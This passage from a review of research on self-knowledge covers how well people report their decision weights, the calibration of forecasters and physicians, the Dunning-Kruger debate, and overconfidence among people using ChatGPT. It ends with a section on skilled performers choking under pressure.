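| Average correlation between reported and estimated weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Observers' average correlation | 0.63 | not tested | 0.32 |
| Named exactly the right method (chance 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

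People knew well how much weight they gave each factor in their choices, and knew this better than observers who had seen every choice. They were less accurate about the method they used to choose, and most did not name exactly the right one. They were still 24% to 35% more likely than observers to get the method right, but this advantage was smaller than the one they had for weights.

Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. Their average guess for the weights was a correlation of 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80. Their average guess for how often people would name the right method, 36%, was almost exactly correct. Decision scientists had evidently underrated how well people knew what mattered to them, but not how well people knew the way they combined it.

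Individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Part of that range is noise, because each person's correlation is based on only nine features. No questionnaire about insight, test of reasoning or measure of experience with such choices reliably predicted who would be accurate. People who feel they understand their own decisions therefore do not seem to understand them better than other people understand theirs.

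The advantage over observers meets Nisbett and Wilson's test, but it does not prove that people watched themselves choosing. Someone might report that size mattered because she knows she has always hated small homes. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because observers who resembled the person demographically did no better and experience of similar choices did not help. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested another control, asking people for their weights before they start. Morris and colleagues asked only afterwards, so their results cannot separate knowing one's preferences from remembering how one applied them. They suggest using subtle visual cues to alter people's choices and testing whether people can report the change, since knowing their own tastes would not help them do so.

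Their method may also make self-knowledge easier than it is in everyday life. People choosing a real home do not have a table of nine labelled features, and making 100 similar choices may encourage simple strategies that are easy to describe. However, errors in the computer's estimates would make people look less accurate than they are.

### Which processes people can report

People report best what they attended to and held in mind while deciding. This includes their goals, the features they compared, any rule they deliberately followed and the thoughts that came to them. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people have this private knowledge, but call it knowledge of content and say that people mistake it for knowledge of process. An acquaintance of theirs claimed to know how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. He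 correctly reported one step, but did not know how his uncle's name had come to him.

Deliberate reasoning consists largely of conscious steps, so someone who can report them in order has reported much of the process. Morris and colleagues' participants could often do this because comparing features in a table is mostly conscious.

Experts describing a procedure they have practised usually remember the main actions, but they leave out how to perform them and what they look for when making a decision. Questions, recordings and other experts' accounts can help them fill in many of these details. They may be reconstructing the details rather than remembering them, so their reports need checking against what they do.

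People are poor at reporting influences that they did not notice or would not think of as reasons. Nisbett and Wilson list the order in which things appear, the contrast with what came just before, another person's posture or tone of voice, and the absence of an event, such as a greeting. People also cannot observe how they recognise a face, retrieve a name or move a finger to a key. Morris and colleagues doubt that anyone could report how the brain accumulates evidence until it has enough to make a choice.

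Mistaken explanations of this kind can last for years because everyday life rarely contradicts them. Nisbett and Wilson give the example of an insomniac who blames stress. He can always find something stressful in his life, and if he sleeps well during his worst week, he can conclude that the stress must have exhausted him.

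## When confident experts are right

An expert who cannot explain a judgement may still know how far to trust it. *Overconfidence*, a textbook chapter by Plous, compares the calibration of two professions. Weather forecasters predicting rain, studied by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler, were almost perfectly calibrated, so it rained about as often as they said it would. Physicians estimating the chance that a patient had pneumonia were substantially overconfident.

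### Forecasters and physicians

Between April 1967 and March 1968, the US Weather Bureau collected its forecasters' rain probabilities nationwide. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the research, reports that the probabilities for the first period ahead differed from the observed frequency of rain by an average of 3 percentage points. So when forecasters gave a 70% chance, it typically rained about 67% to 73% of the time. For the third period ahead, the average difference was 5 points.

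Other groups of forecasters did worse. In 1951, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City overstated the chance of rain at most probability levels, perhaps because people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet. Murphy and Winkler found the same tendency in forecasts from Montana and Seattle. Murphy attributed the Weather Bureau's better results to years of practice with probabilities and to the forecasts being part of the job rather than an experiment. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded that forecasters can give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature.

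Forecasters also need a clearly defined event to predict. In Hartford, Connecticut, it was unclear whether forecasters meant to count less than a hundredth of an inch as rain. Their twelve-hour forecasts were too low if such small amounts counted and very good if they did not.

Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009), in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, a reprint of their 1981 study, examined physicians at an outpatient clinic treating patients who might have pneumonia. The physicians overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but they gave sensible weight to the presence or absence of each symptom and seemed to allow correctly for how common the disease was. Their estimates could therefore have ranked patients fairly well despite being too high.

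Physicians may state a higher probability of pneumonia for the same reason as the Salt Lake City forecasters, since missing a case is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. The error would then lie partly in what physicians say rather than what they believe. Research on forecasts of patient survival suggests that both contribute to errors. In *Bias and asymmetric loss in expert forecasts*, physicians' private beliefs were already poorly calibrated and leaned towards longer survival, and the bias grew when they had to give a single number.

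Inflated probability estimates need not lead to bad treatment. In *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, Christensen-Szalanski found that most physicians seemed to have a cut-off probability above which they acted as though the patient had pneumonia. A physician whose estimates run high could compensate by using a high cut-off. But the cut-offs differed greatly between physicians, so one physician's "60%" would be a poor guide for a colleague.

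Calibration also varies within a profession. In *Receiver operating characteristic analysis of diagnostic skill*, 56 paediatricians at different stages of training estimated the chance of a positive result for 392 chest X-rays and 595 throat cultures. More experienced paediatricians were better calibrated about the X-rays but not about the cultures, perhaps because a sore throat gives few visible clues to its cause.

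### Overconfidence and the hard-easy effect

Most participants in calibration experiments resemble the physicians more than the forecasters. *The Psychology of Confidence*, a report by the research company Perceptronics on a later version of the same review, gives a typical result of 80% average confidence with 65% of answers right. When people say they are certain, they may be right only 80% of the time.

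The gap depends on how hard the questions are. The first two rows of the table come from experiments by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff that Plous describes. In the last two rows, people used personality test results to judge whether men were in hospital for psychiatric or medical reasons.

| Task | Average confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Will this stock rise or fall? | 65% | 47% |
| Did a European or an Asian child draw this? | 68% | 53% |
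| Typical calibration study | 80% | 65% |
| Psychiatric or medical patient (undergraduates, all cases) | 78% | 70% |
| Psychiatric or medical patient (all judges, easy cases) | 83% | 87% |

People are overconfident about hard questions and slightly underconfident about easy ones, a pattern known as the hard-easy effect. They notice difficulty but adjust their confidence too little for it. Across 16 of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments, accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%.

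Knowing a subject does not make people well calibrated about it. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. The students got 76% right on both sets and were no better calibrated on the psychology questions than on the general ones.

People are also willing to bet money on answers they feel certain of. In one experiment Plous describes, people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. In a follow-up, 13 of 19 people agreed to bet on the answers they had given odds of 50 to 1 or better, and all 13 would have lost money if the experimenters had collected.

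Calibration is even worse when people have to give a range. Plous reports that in nearly 15,000 judgements, people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the true figure, but only 68% of the ranges did. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy call this error overprecision and distinguish it from overrating one's performance and overrating oneself relative to others. They found overprecision the most persistent of the three.

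### Tricky questions and random error

Part of this overconfidence may come from how researchers choose their questions. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn about items such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, which most people get wrong because the obvious clue misleads them. Suppose a topic has 100 possible questions, and a clue gives the right answer to 80 of them. A person who relies on the clue and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated across all 100. But if a researcher who likes surprising questions picks all 20 on which the clue fails and only 40 on which it works, the same person will get 67% right and look overconfident, even though she judged the clue's reliability correctly.

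Random error can also distort calibration curves. Suppose someone answers 100 questions on which her true chance of being right is 90% and 100 on which it is 60%. If she always knew which were which, her calibration would be perfect. If she mistakes a random fifth of each set for the other, the answers she rates at 90% will include 20 with only a 60% chance of being right, and 84% of them will be right overall. Of those she rates at 60%, 66% will be right. She will look overconfident when she is sure and underconfident when she is doubtful, even though her average confidence matches her accuracy, at 75%.

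Errors in judging one's own knowledge can also raise average confidence if the scale starts at 50%, as in many two-choice experiments. Someone who is only guessing cannot give a rating below 50%, so any mistake about how much she knows raises her rating. This must account for some of the excess confidence about stocks and children's drawings.

Regression to the mean could also produce a hard-easy effect, since some questions look hard only because the people who answered them were unlucky. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff checked this by assembling a hard test and an easy test from questions they had used before and giving them to new groups of 48 and 45 people. The hard-easy effect was about the same size, so such luck cannot explain it. The check does not rule out tricky questions as an explanation, because they would also be tricky for the new groups.

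Predictions are a better test of whether tricky questions cause overconfidence, because researchers cannot know in advance which future events the usual clue will get wrong. In experiments that Perceptronics reports, people predicted the results of elections and sporting contests in the coming month. Their confidence was almost the same as other people's confidence about past facts of the same difficulty. Plous also cites more than 10,000 predictions that people made about their own and others' behaviour, which showed 10% to 15% overconfidence. The choice of questions and random error therefore probably account for some, but not all, of the overconfidence in quizzes.

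### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started from opposite opinions of experts. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if it seemed to work. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt strongly that he could tell who would do well, even after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless.

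In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein agreed that intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings an answer to mind from memory. The answer is reliable only if the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and the person has had an adequate chance to learn them through repeated practice and good feedback.

A nurse in a neonatal intensive care unit meets both conditions. Infants developing a dangerous infection show signs of it before their blood tests turn positive, so the environment contains valid cues. Researchers who questioned nurses able to spot these infants early identified several cues, including some missing from the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. An experienced nurse has seen many sick infants, and the blood test or the infant's condition soon shows whether her suspicion was right.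 Her feeling that an infant is ill therefore deserves attention even if she can't say what prompted it. However, the interviews were about particular incidents and do not establish how often nurses raise false alarms.

Stock trading fails the first condition because it offers few valid cues to learn. If public information reliably showed that a share would rise, people would buy it until the price reflected that information. Prices move all day, so traders get feedback faster than nurses do, but most of it is noise. After a run of lucky trades, a trader may even come to believe in a pattern that does not exist. A trader's confidence is a poor guide to how the next trade will turn out, even after many years of experience.

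Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked them by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected the patients he suspected and his hunches came true.

Even in a good environment, professionals can be skilled at some parts of their work and poor at others. For this reason, a review of professions cited by Kahneman and Klein lists nurses, physicians and auditors both among those with real expertise and among those without it. Auditors may judge accounts receivable well but do much worse at detecting fraud. Weather forecasters are less successful at predicting hail than ordinary rain.

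People cannot tell by introspection which of their intuitions come from skill. Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, whatever its quality. Plous describes a 1965 study that supports this, in which psychologists and students read a case history in four parts and answered the same questions after each. At first they got 26% of the answers right, little better than chance, and were 33% confident. As they read on, their confidence kept rising but their accuracy did not improve significantly, and by the end more than 90% were overconfident.

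Kahneman and Klein conclude that feeling sure is not a reliable sign of being right, because the relationship between confidence and accuracy varies too much. Confidence does usually predict accuracy in simple perceptual tasks, where people have had a lifetime of practice. Whether to believe a confident expert depends on how predictable the subject is and what chance the expert has had to learn it.

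### Training in calibration

According to Perceptronics, simply warning people about overconfidence does not help, but showing them their own results does. Lichtenstein and colleagues review a 1958 experiment in which 14 people judged whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and saw their calibration curves after each of five sessions. The average gap between their confidence and accuracy fell by 48%, while it rose by 36% among six people who did not get this feedback.

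Calibration training helps less on other tasks than on the one practised. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that training improved calibration modestly on several related tasks and not at all on two others. About a third of their volunteers already used probabilities well on some tasks before training. Results were more hopeful in a smaller 1961 experiment, where eight people who practised on coloured dots, general statements and lifted weights were then better calibrated about word pairs than eight who had received no feedback.

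Training may also change the numbers people give without improving their sense of what they know. Perceptronics describes a comparison of three groups on 500 general knowledge questions. Fifteen people who had trained a year earlier were still somewhat better calibrated than 12 untrained people. Eight academic experts on confidence had lowered their average confidence to slightly below their accuracy, but their calibration curves were as flat as those of the untrained people because they were no better at separating what they knew from what they didn't.

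The other method that has helped is having people list reasons why their answer might be wrong, though one later experiment in which people gave reasons both for and against found no benefit. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025), a guide for decision makers, compares calibration to physical fitness, which people can build through habit. The experiments support this for the tasks people practise, but they give little reason to expect that training on quiz questions will make someone a better judge of business plans.

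### Feedback on answers and feedback on confidence

The 28 undergraduates who judged psychiatric and medical patients later went through the cases again in two groups. One group learned some simple rules and found out which of their answers were right. Their accuracy rose from 67% to 73%, while their confidence stayed at 78%. The other group saw their calibration scores and curves after every 50 cases. Their confidence fell from 78% to 74%, while their accuracy stayed at 68%. Both groups became better calibrated, but only the first got better at the task. The groups were small, and the rules may have helped the first group more than the feedback did.

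Feedback on answers differs from feedback on probabilities because a single case can show that an answer was wrong but can rarely show that a probability was. If a forecaster says there is a 70% chance of rain and the day is dry, she has not necessarily made a mistake, since three in ten such days should be dry. Suppose it rains on only 55% of the days to which she gives 70%. Ten of those days would include five or six wet ones on average instead of seven, a difference that chance could easily produce. Over 100 days, the expected shortfall would be more than three times the standard error, and she could be fairly sure that her forecasts were too high.

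Few people see enough evidence about their own confidence to tell whether it is well calibrated. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a person who said 20% when she should have said 35%, and 80% when she should have said 70%. On a test of 100 questions, she could have up to a 50% chance of appearing perfectly calibrated. Learners can also become well calibrated just by rating every answer at their overall success rate, so a trainer has to check their metacognitive sensitivity too.

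Weather forecasters can learn both whether it rained and how accurate their probabilities are. *Managing Overconfidence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, notes that early in the twentieth century they said only whether it would rain, whereas forecasts now include a probability. This gives them thousands of recorded probabilities to compare with the weather. A physician who sees a clear X-ray learns that this patient did not have pneumonia. To find out whether she tends to overestimate the probability of pneumonia, she would have to record an estimate for every patient, including those she thinks are healthy, and later check how many patients at each probability level were ill.

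## Whether poor performers fail to see their own errors

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued that the skills people need to do a task well are often the ones they need to judge how well they did it. Someone who knows little grammar, for example, will write ungrammatical sentences and not notice the errors. Kruger and Dunning called this a dual burden. They reported that the least skilled people overrated themselves the most, a pattern psychologists now call the Dunning-Kruger effect. Critics reply that most of this pattern would appear even if poor performers judged their own performance as well as everyone else does.

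### Four experiments at Cornell

In one experiment, Justin Kruger and David Dunning gave 45 Cornell University undergraduates 20 logic questions from a guide to the law school admission test. The students then estimated how many they had got right and their percentile rank, the percentage of classmates they thought they had beaten. The bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed their scores at the 62nd. They thought they had answered an average of 14.2 questions correctly, but the actual average was 9.6. The top quarter underestimated their rank, placing their scores at the 68th percentile when they were at the 86th.

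The results were similar for humour. Sixty-five students rated 30 jokes, and Kruger and Dunning compared their ratings with those of professional comedians. The students who agreed least with the comedians scored at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 58th.

Two further experiments tested the explanation. Some weeks after 84 students had taken a grammar test, the researchers invited back 17 of the lowest scorers and 19 of the highest to mark five other students' answers. The high scorers' marks correlated at 0.66 with the real scores, and the low scorers' marks at 0.37. After marking, the low scorers did not lower their estimates of their own rank, but the high scorers raised theirs, apparently because they had assumed everyone else found the test as easy as they did.

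The last experiment gave 140 students ten puzzles, each with four cards, such as A, 7, B and 4. Students had to say which cards they must turn over to test a rule, such as that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The answer here is A and 4, but many people choose the 7. The bottom quarter of students solved 0.3 puzzles on average and thought they had solved 5.5. Half of all the students, chosen at random, then spent ten minutes studying how to solve such puzzles. The low scorers who had this lesson lowered their estimates of how many they had solved from 5.3 to 1.0, while those who did not raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

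Kruger and Dunning compared poor performers to patients with anosognosia. However, a ten-minute lesson corrected the students' self-assessments, whereas some paralysed patients still denied their paralysis after three demonstrations. The lesson also worked much like an answer key, so its effect shows that people can recognise their mistakes once they know the right method, which is part of the dual-burden claim, but not that the low scorers were worse than others at judging themselves with the knowledge they had.

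### If everyone made the same guess

In the logic experiment, the correlations between students' estimates and their results ranged from 0.05 to 0.19, and none was statistically significant. If none of the students had any idea how they had done and all guessed the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter would overrate itself by about 52 points and the top quarter would underrate itself by about 22, because the average percentile ranks of those quarters are always 12.5 and 87.5. The table compares this hypothetical class with three of the real ones.

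| Test | Bottom quarter, real rank | Bottom quarter, own estimate | Top quarter, real rank | Top quarter, own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 12 | 62 | 86 | 68 |
| Grammar | 10 | 61 | 89 | 70 |
| Card puzzles | 13 | 53 | 90 | 79 |
| Everyone guesses 65 | 12.5 | 65 | 87.5 | 65 |

The logic students look much like the imaginary class. In the card puzzles, students' estimates rose more with their real rank, so those students had some idea of how well they had done.

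Kruger and Dunning expected the objection that their result was a statistical artefact. They argued that an artefact would produce equal errors in the top and bottom quarters, whereas the bottom quarter's errors were nearly four times as large. But the errors would be equal only if people guessed the 50th percentile on average. People tend to rate themselves above average, and an average guess above 50 is further from the bottom quarter's true ranks than from the top quarter's.

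The table also shows that in all three experiments the worst performers gave themselves a lower rank than the best performers did, contrary to the popular belief that the least competent people are the most confident.

### Luck in the scores

Test scores are partly luck, which alone can make people with perfect self-knowledge seem to misjudge their ability. Suppose 100 students know a subject equally well. Each has a 65% chance of answering any question correctly on a 20-question test, and each correctly expects to get 13 right. By chance, the bottom quarter will average about 10.3 and the top quarter about 15.7. A researcher who sorts the students by score will find that the bottom quarter overrated itself by nearly three questions and the top quarter underrated itself by the same amount. On a second test, both groups would average about 13.

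This is regression to the mean, which can also make people seem unaware of things they saw. It probably strongly affected the logic experiment, where the top and bottom quarters were 7.3 questions apart, since luck alone would have separated them by about 5.4.

Researchers can remove this problem by ranking people on one test and comparing their estimates with their scores on another. *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (Dunning, 2022) cites a similar study by Feld and colleagues, who asked economics students to estimate their exam results but ranked them by their grades in earlier courses. The weaker students still overrated themselves more, though the effect was somewhat smaller.

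Luck therefore does not account for the whole effect. But separate tests do not correct for students' vague estimates of their own performance. If students of every ability expect a B, the weak ones will overrate themselves no matter how carefully a researcher measures their skill.

### Do poor performers judge themselves worse?

To test the dual burden, researchers have to find a way in which poor performers judge themselves differently from other people. In 2020 the psychologists Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski reasoned that if less able people had less insight, their self-ratings would scatter more widely, and the line relating self-ratings to ability would bend. They asked 929 people to rate their own intelligence and take a reasoning test. The scatter was about the same at every level of ability, and the line was essentially straight.

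Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence in low performers*, used much larger samples and found a slight bend in the relation between actual and estimated scores. They gave Kruger and Dunning's grammar questions to 3,515 people and the logic questions to 3,543. They also modelled how a rational person would estimate her score by combining what she expected before the test with her impression of each answer. Someone who expects to get 14 right but feels that she got 8 should estimate a number in between, since her impressions may be wrong. Low scorers with ordinary expectations would then overrate themselves even if they could judge their answers as well as anyone else.

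Jansen and colleagues compared two versions of this model. In one, everybody had the same chance of misjudging whether an answer was right. In the other, people with lower scores had a higher chance of doing so. The second version fitted better on both tests. In the logic test, its best estimate was that someone with no right answers would misjudge each answer 50% of the time, the same as guessing, and someone with full marks 35% of the time.

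The evidence for the second version was statistically strong, but its total squared error was only about 1% lower for grammar and 1.6% lower for logic. The two versions differ mainly for people with extreme scores, so they look almost identical when researchers divide people into quarters. This may be why Gignac and Zajenkowski found no bend, though they also asked people about their general intelligence rather than about a test they had just taken.

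Both studies used one overall self-rating per person, which cannot separate bias from poor insight, as Fleming and Lau pointed out. In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) instead collected confidence ratings for individual answers, after a journal had reviewed their plan. They had 151 university students and graduates solve puzzles by choosing which of two pieces completed a grid of shapes. The first 48 puzzles measured skill. In the next 90, people also rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each answer, and at the end they estimated their rank and score.

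The usual pattern appeared even though the researchers measured skill separately. The less skilled people were, the more they overrated their rank (a correlation of −0.57) and their score (−0.43). The ratings for single answers gave a more detailed picture:

| Measure | Correlation with performance (d') | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive sensitivity (meta-d') | 0.66 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Metacognitive efficiency (M-ratio) | −0.13 | −0.29 to 0.05 |
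| Average confidence | 0.30 | 0.13 to 0.45 |

Poor performers were much worse than good performers at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But as measured by the M-ratio, which adjusts for how much people knew, they used the information they had as well as good performers did.

According to Rahnev's figures, the M-ratio is so unreliable with 90 trials that a true correlation of 0.5 between metacognitive efficiency and performance would appear as only about 0.2. The interval ends at 0.05, below that value, so it rules out a link that strong. A weak link is still possible, especially since the M-ratio tends to fall slightly as performance rises, which could hide it.

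The poorest performers were also less confident than the best. Their average rating was about 2.3, the same as top performers' average for their wrong answers. A defender of the dual-burden account might say that people who are almost guessing should choose 1, "very uncertain". McIntosh and colleagues reply that even top performers avoid the bottom of the scale when they know they are struggling. The ratings cannot settle this disagreement because they are not probabilities.

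McIntosh and colleagues then estimated how much metacognition contributed to the link between low skill and overrating. For estimates of rank, differences in metacognition slightly weakened the link, by 0.15, while performance strengthened it by 0.69. Some of this is arithmetic, as they also argue, because the error is the estimate minus the performance, so a low performance automatically makes the error larger. People's estimates of their rank correlated with their performance at only 0.43, so the estimates stayed near the middle while the real results spread out.

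These findings fit those of Jansen and colleagues fairly well. In Jansen and colleagues' better model, poor performers are more likely to misjudge each answer, which means they have lower sensitivity, and McIntosh and colleagues also found this. The two studies disagree about how much lower sensitivity contributes to overrating. Jansen and colleagues needed it to explain a slight bend in the line, but McIntosh and colleagues found that it did not explain the general trend.

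### People who follow the wrong rule

Dunning's reply to his critics responded to an earlier article by McIntosh and Sergio Della Sala and was published before McIntosh and colleagues' report. His best evidence concerns people who have a definite but mistaken idea of how to do something. He and his colleagues asked how much £100 would be worth after 20 years at 5% interest, compounded annually. The answer is £265, but some people think the money grows by £5 a year and answer £200, quite confidently. People with no theory about interest are more likely to know that they are guessing.

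The card puzzles may work the same way. With four cards, there are 16 possible selections, so someone choosing at random would solve about 0.6 puzzles in ten. The bottom quarter averaged only 0.3, which suggests most of them were consistently applying a wrong rule. *Dunning-Kruger Effect*, a 2021 study, found that intuitive errors predict overconfidence on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. One asks the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The intuitive answer is ten cents, but the correct answer is five.

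McIntosh and colleagues accept that people who follow a wrong rule may be confident and incompetent, though they regard this as a special case. Their puzzles did not test this case, because people who did badly on them were mostly unsure. How special the case is depends on the subject, and misconceptions are common in finance and medicine. Dunning cites a survey of 1,300 Americans in which about a third claimed to know as much about the causes of autism as doctors and scientists. This group knew the least about autism and believed many myths about it.

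Another of his examples is weaker. Of 95 medical students learning to revive patients whose hearts had stopped, 36 failed a test, and only three of them realised it. After watching a video of themselves, 17 realised it. These numbers do not depend on ranking the students, so regression to the mean cannot explain them. But if nearly every student assumed they had passed, those who failed would be wrong even if they were no worse than the others at judging themselves.

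### Are the ablest people the most overconfident?

Dawson and de Meza (2026), in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, go further than other critics of the Dunning-Kruger effect and argue that it runs the other way. They reanalysed large replications with a statistical model that allows for random variation in both people's test scores and their estimates. According to the University of Bath's summary of the paper, *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head*, overconfidence was widespread but greatest among the most able.

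Correcting for luck can reverse the pattern. Suppose people's estimates rise by 0.6 of a question for every extra question they get right. Low scorers then overrate themselves the most, because estimates rise more slowly than scores. But some of the difference in scores is luck, which people's estimates do not follow. If ability accounts for 60% of the variation in scores, estimates rise by 0.6 / 0.6 = 1 question for each question's worth of ability, and people at every level are equally overconfident. If ability accounts for only 50%, estimates rise by 1.2 questions, and the most able people are the most overconfident.

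The answer therefore depends on how much of the variation the model attributes to luck. Correcting for luck can also go too far, because someone who happens to get questions on a topic she knows well will score higher, notice that she is doing well, and raise her estimate too.

The reversal is also hard to reconcile with the studies that measured skill separately. Feld and colleagues ranked students by earlier grades, McIntosh and colleagues used a separate set of puzzles, and both found that less skilled people overrated themselves more. Random error in a separate measure of skill can weaken this relationship but cannot reverse it. The most skilled people may be the most overconfident on some tests, but not in general.

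Dawson and de Meza explain their result with an evolutionary theory. The biologist Robert Trivers had proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others more convincingly. Dawson and de Meza suggest that others believe such people because overconfidence is an honest signal of ability. Overrating oneself leads to bad decisions, but these harm able people less, and able people gain more from having others recognise their ability. This might explain why people are overconfident in general, but it does not help settle how much of a test score is luck.

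### Which version survives

When people give a single estimate of how they did, those who did worst usually overrate themselves the most. In one study that Dunning cites, over 1,100 medical students predicted their grades on a final exam. Those who got a D+ or lower had expected a B− on average, while those who got an A had expected a B+. A student who wrongly expects a B− may not seek help, whether the error comes from poor insight or from a vague guess.

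The dual-burden explanation holds only in a limited form. People who know less about a subject are worse at telling which of their answers are wrong, because answering correctly and spotting errors draw on the same knowledge. Nobody has shown that they are also worse at using the knowledge they have, and their trouble spotting errors does not seem to be the main reason they overrate themselves. Luck, vague estimates and a general tendency to expect a good result explain most of this overrating. The main exception is people who have learned something false and apply it with confidence.

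Kruger and Dunning thought the effect was limited to some tasks. In their view, bad golfers know they are bad because they can see where the ball goes, and nobody overrates their ability to translate Slovenian proverbs. But McIntosh and colleagues found the same pattern when people pointed at a dot or remembered its position, tasks that require hardly any knowledge. This favours a statistical explanation, which applies to any task in which people cannot easily tell how well they have done.

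### Working with AI tools

People who answer questions with an AI system have to judge a performance that is only partly their own. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave the same 20 logic questions to 246 people, who had to consult ChatGPT at least once per question. They got 13.0 right on average and thought they had got 16.5. Jansen and colleagues' participants, who worked without AI, got 9.5 right and thought they had got 10.9. ChatGPT seemed to raise people's scores and make them more overconfident.

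The second experiment included its own comparison group, and offered everyone a bonus for estimating their score accurately.

| | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| People | 207 | 245 |
| Right answers out of 20 | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| Estimated right answers | 13.6 | 17.1 |
| Overestimate | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Average confidence when right (0 to 100) | 78 | 86 |
| Average confidence when wrong (0 to 100) | 73 | 83 |
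| AUC2 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

People with ChatGPT overestimated their scores by as much as people without it, and their confidence was as good a guide to which answers were right. On average, ChatGPT raised their estimates by 3.5 questions and their scores by 3.6. The overestimate was probably larger in the first experiment because other researchers had recruited its comparison group elsewhere.

However, *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* reports that people who made diagnostic decisions without help had the closest match between confidence and accuracy, and that handing parts of the work to AI worsened the match. Differences in the tasks and kinds of help may explain the disagreement.

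Fernandes and colleagues also concluded from a computational model that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared when people used ChatGPT. The lowest-scoring quarter of people still overrated themselves more than the highest-scoring quarter, but in the model a general tendency to overestimate was enough to explain the difference. ChatGPT made people's scores more alike, which left less variation in skill for their estimates to reflect. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that the tool may have made people equally skilled and equally unaware of their errors.

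Much of the overconfidence seems to have come from overestimating ChatGPT. After the first experiment, participants thought that ChatGPT alone would have solved about 17 or 18 of the 20 problems, but it averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. They thought that they would have solved only 11.6 without it. About 59% described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Someone who works this way learns little about whether each answer is right and has to rely on a general belief about how reliable the tool is.

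In both experiments, people who reported a better technical understanding of AI overrated their scores slightly more (correlations of 0.21 and 0.20). They rated their own understanding, so some may have overrated that too. The size and direction of the error also depend on the tool. Participants used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. If they had made the same estimates with a system that solved 19 of the 20 problems, they would have been underconfident.

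## When attention to oneself harms skilled performance

Skilled performers may sometimes attend too closely to what they are doing, whereas people who paste a question into ChatGPT and accept the answer attend too little to the work to judge it well. A golfer who rarely misses a short putt in practice may miss the one that would win a tournament, perhaps because she has started to watch herself putting. DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues (2011) call it "choking under pressure" when people perform below their ability because the stakes are high.

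### Two accounts of choking

With practice, the steps of a skill merge into a routine that no longer occupies working memory. The psychologist Rich Masters proposed that anxious performers go back to controlling the routine deliberately, using what they know about its steps. The routine then splits into separate steps again, as it was during learning. Performers have to start each step separately, which slows the movement and creates a chance of error between steps. Beilock (2003), in *When Performance Fails*, calls this the explicit monitoring theory.

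According to the rival distraction theory, performers choke because worries about the result take up working memory needed for the task, so they attend too little to what they are doing.

If pressure harms performance by distracting people, a second task should make them perform worse, but if it harms performance by making them watch themselves, a second task should help. In 1997, Lewis and Linder had people putt under pressure while counting backwards from 100, and the counting reduced the harm.

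Beilock found the opposite pattern in mental arithmetic, where pressure lowered accuracy on hard, unfamiliar problems, which require people to hold several numbers in mind. Her volunteers judged statements such as "51 ≡ 19 (mod 4)", which is true if 51 minus 19 divides exactly by 4. Pressure did not harm accuracy on easy problems, or on hard ones that people had already solved many times and could answer from memory. Pressure therefore seems to harm difficult reasoning by distracting people, and practised movements by drawing attention to them. Only the harm to practised movements suggests that self-monitoring interferes with performance.

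### What golfers remember about a putt

If experts do not attend to the steps of a putt, they should remember little about them afterwards. Beilock and Thomas Carr tested this with 16 members of a university golf team and 32 inexperienced golfers, of whom 16 were athletes from other sports and 16 were other students. Everyone listed the steps of a typical putt. After their 70th putt, they unexpectedly had to describe the one they had just taken.

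| Group | Steps listed for a typical putt | Steps recalled from the last putt |
|---|---|---|
| Students new to golf | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Athletes new to golf | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Golf team | 8.4 | 5.6 |

The golf team knew the most about putting in general but remembered the least about the putt they had just taken. This pattern remained when Beilock and Carr excluded steps such as reading the green, which had become unnecessary because everyone putted repeatedly from the same spot. Having less to assess therefore does not fully explain why the team remembered less.

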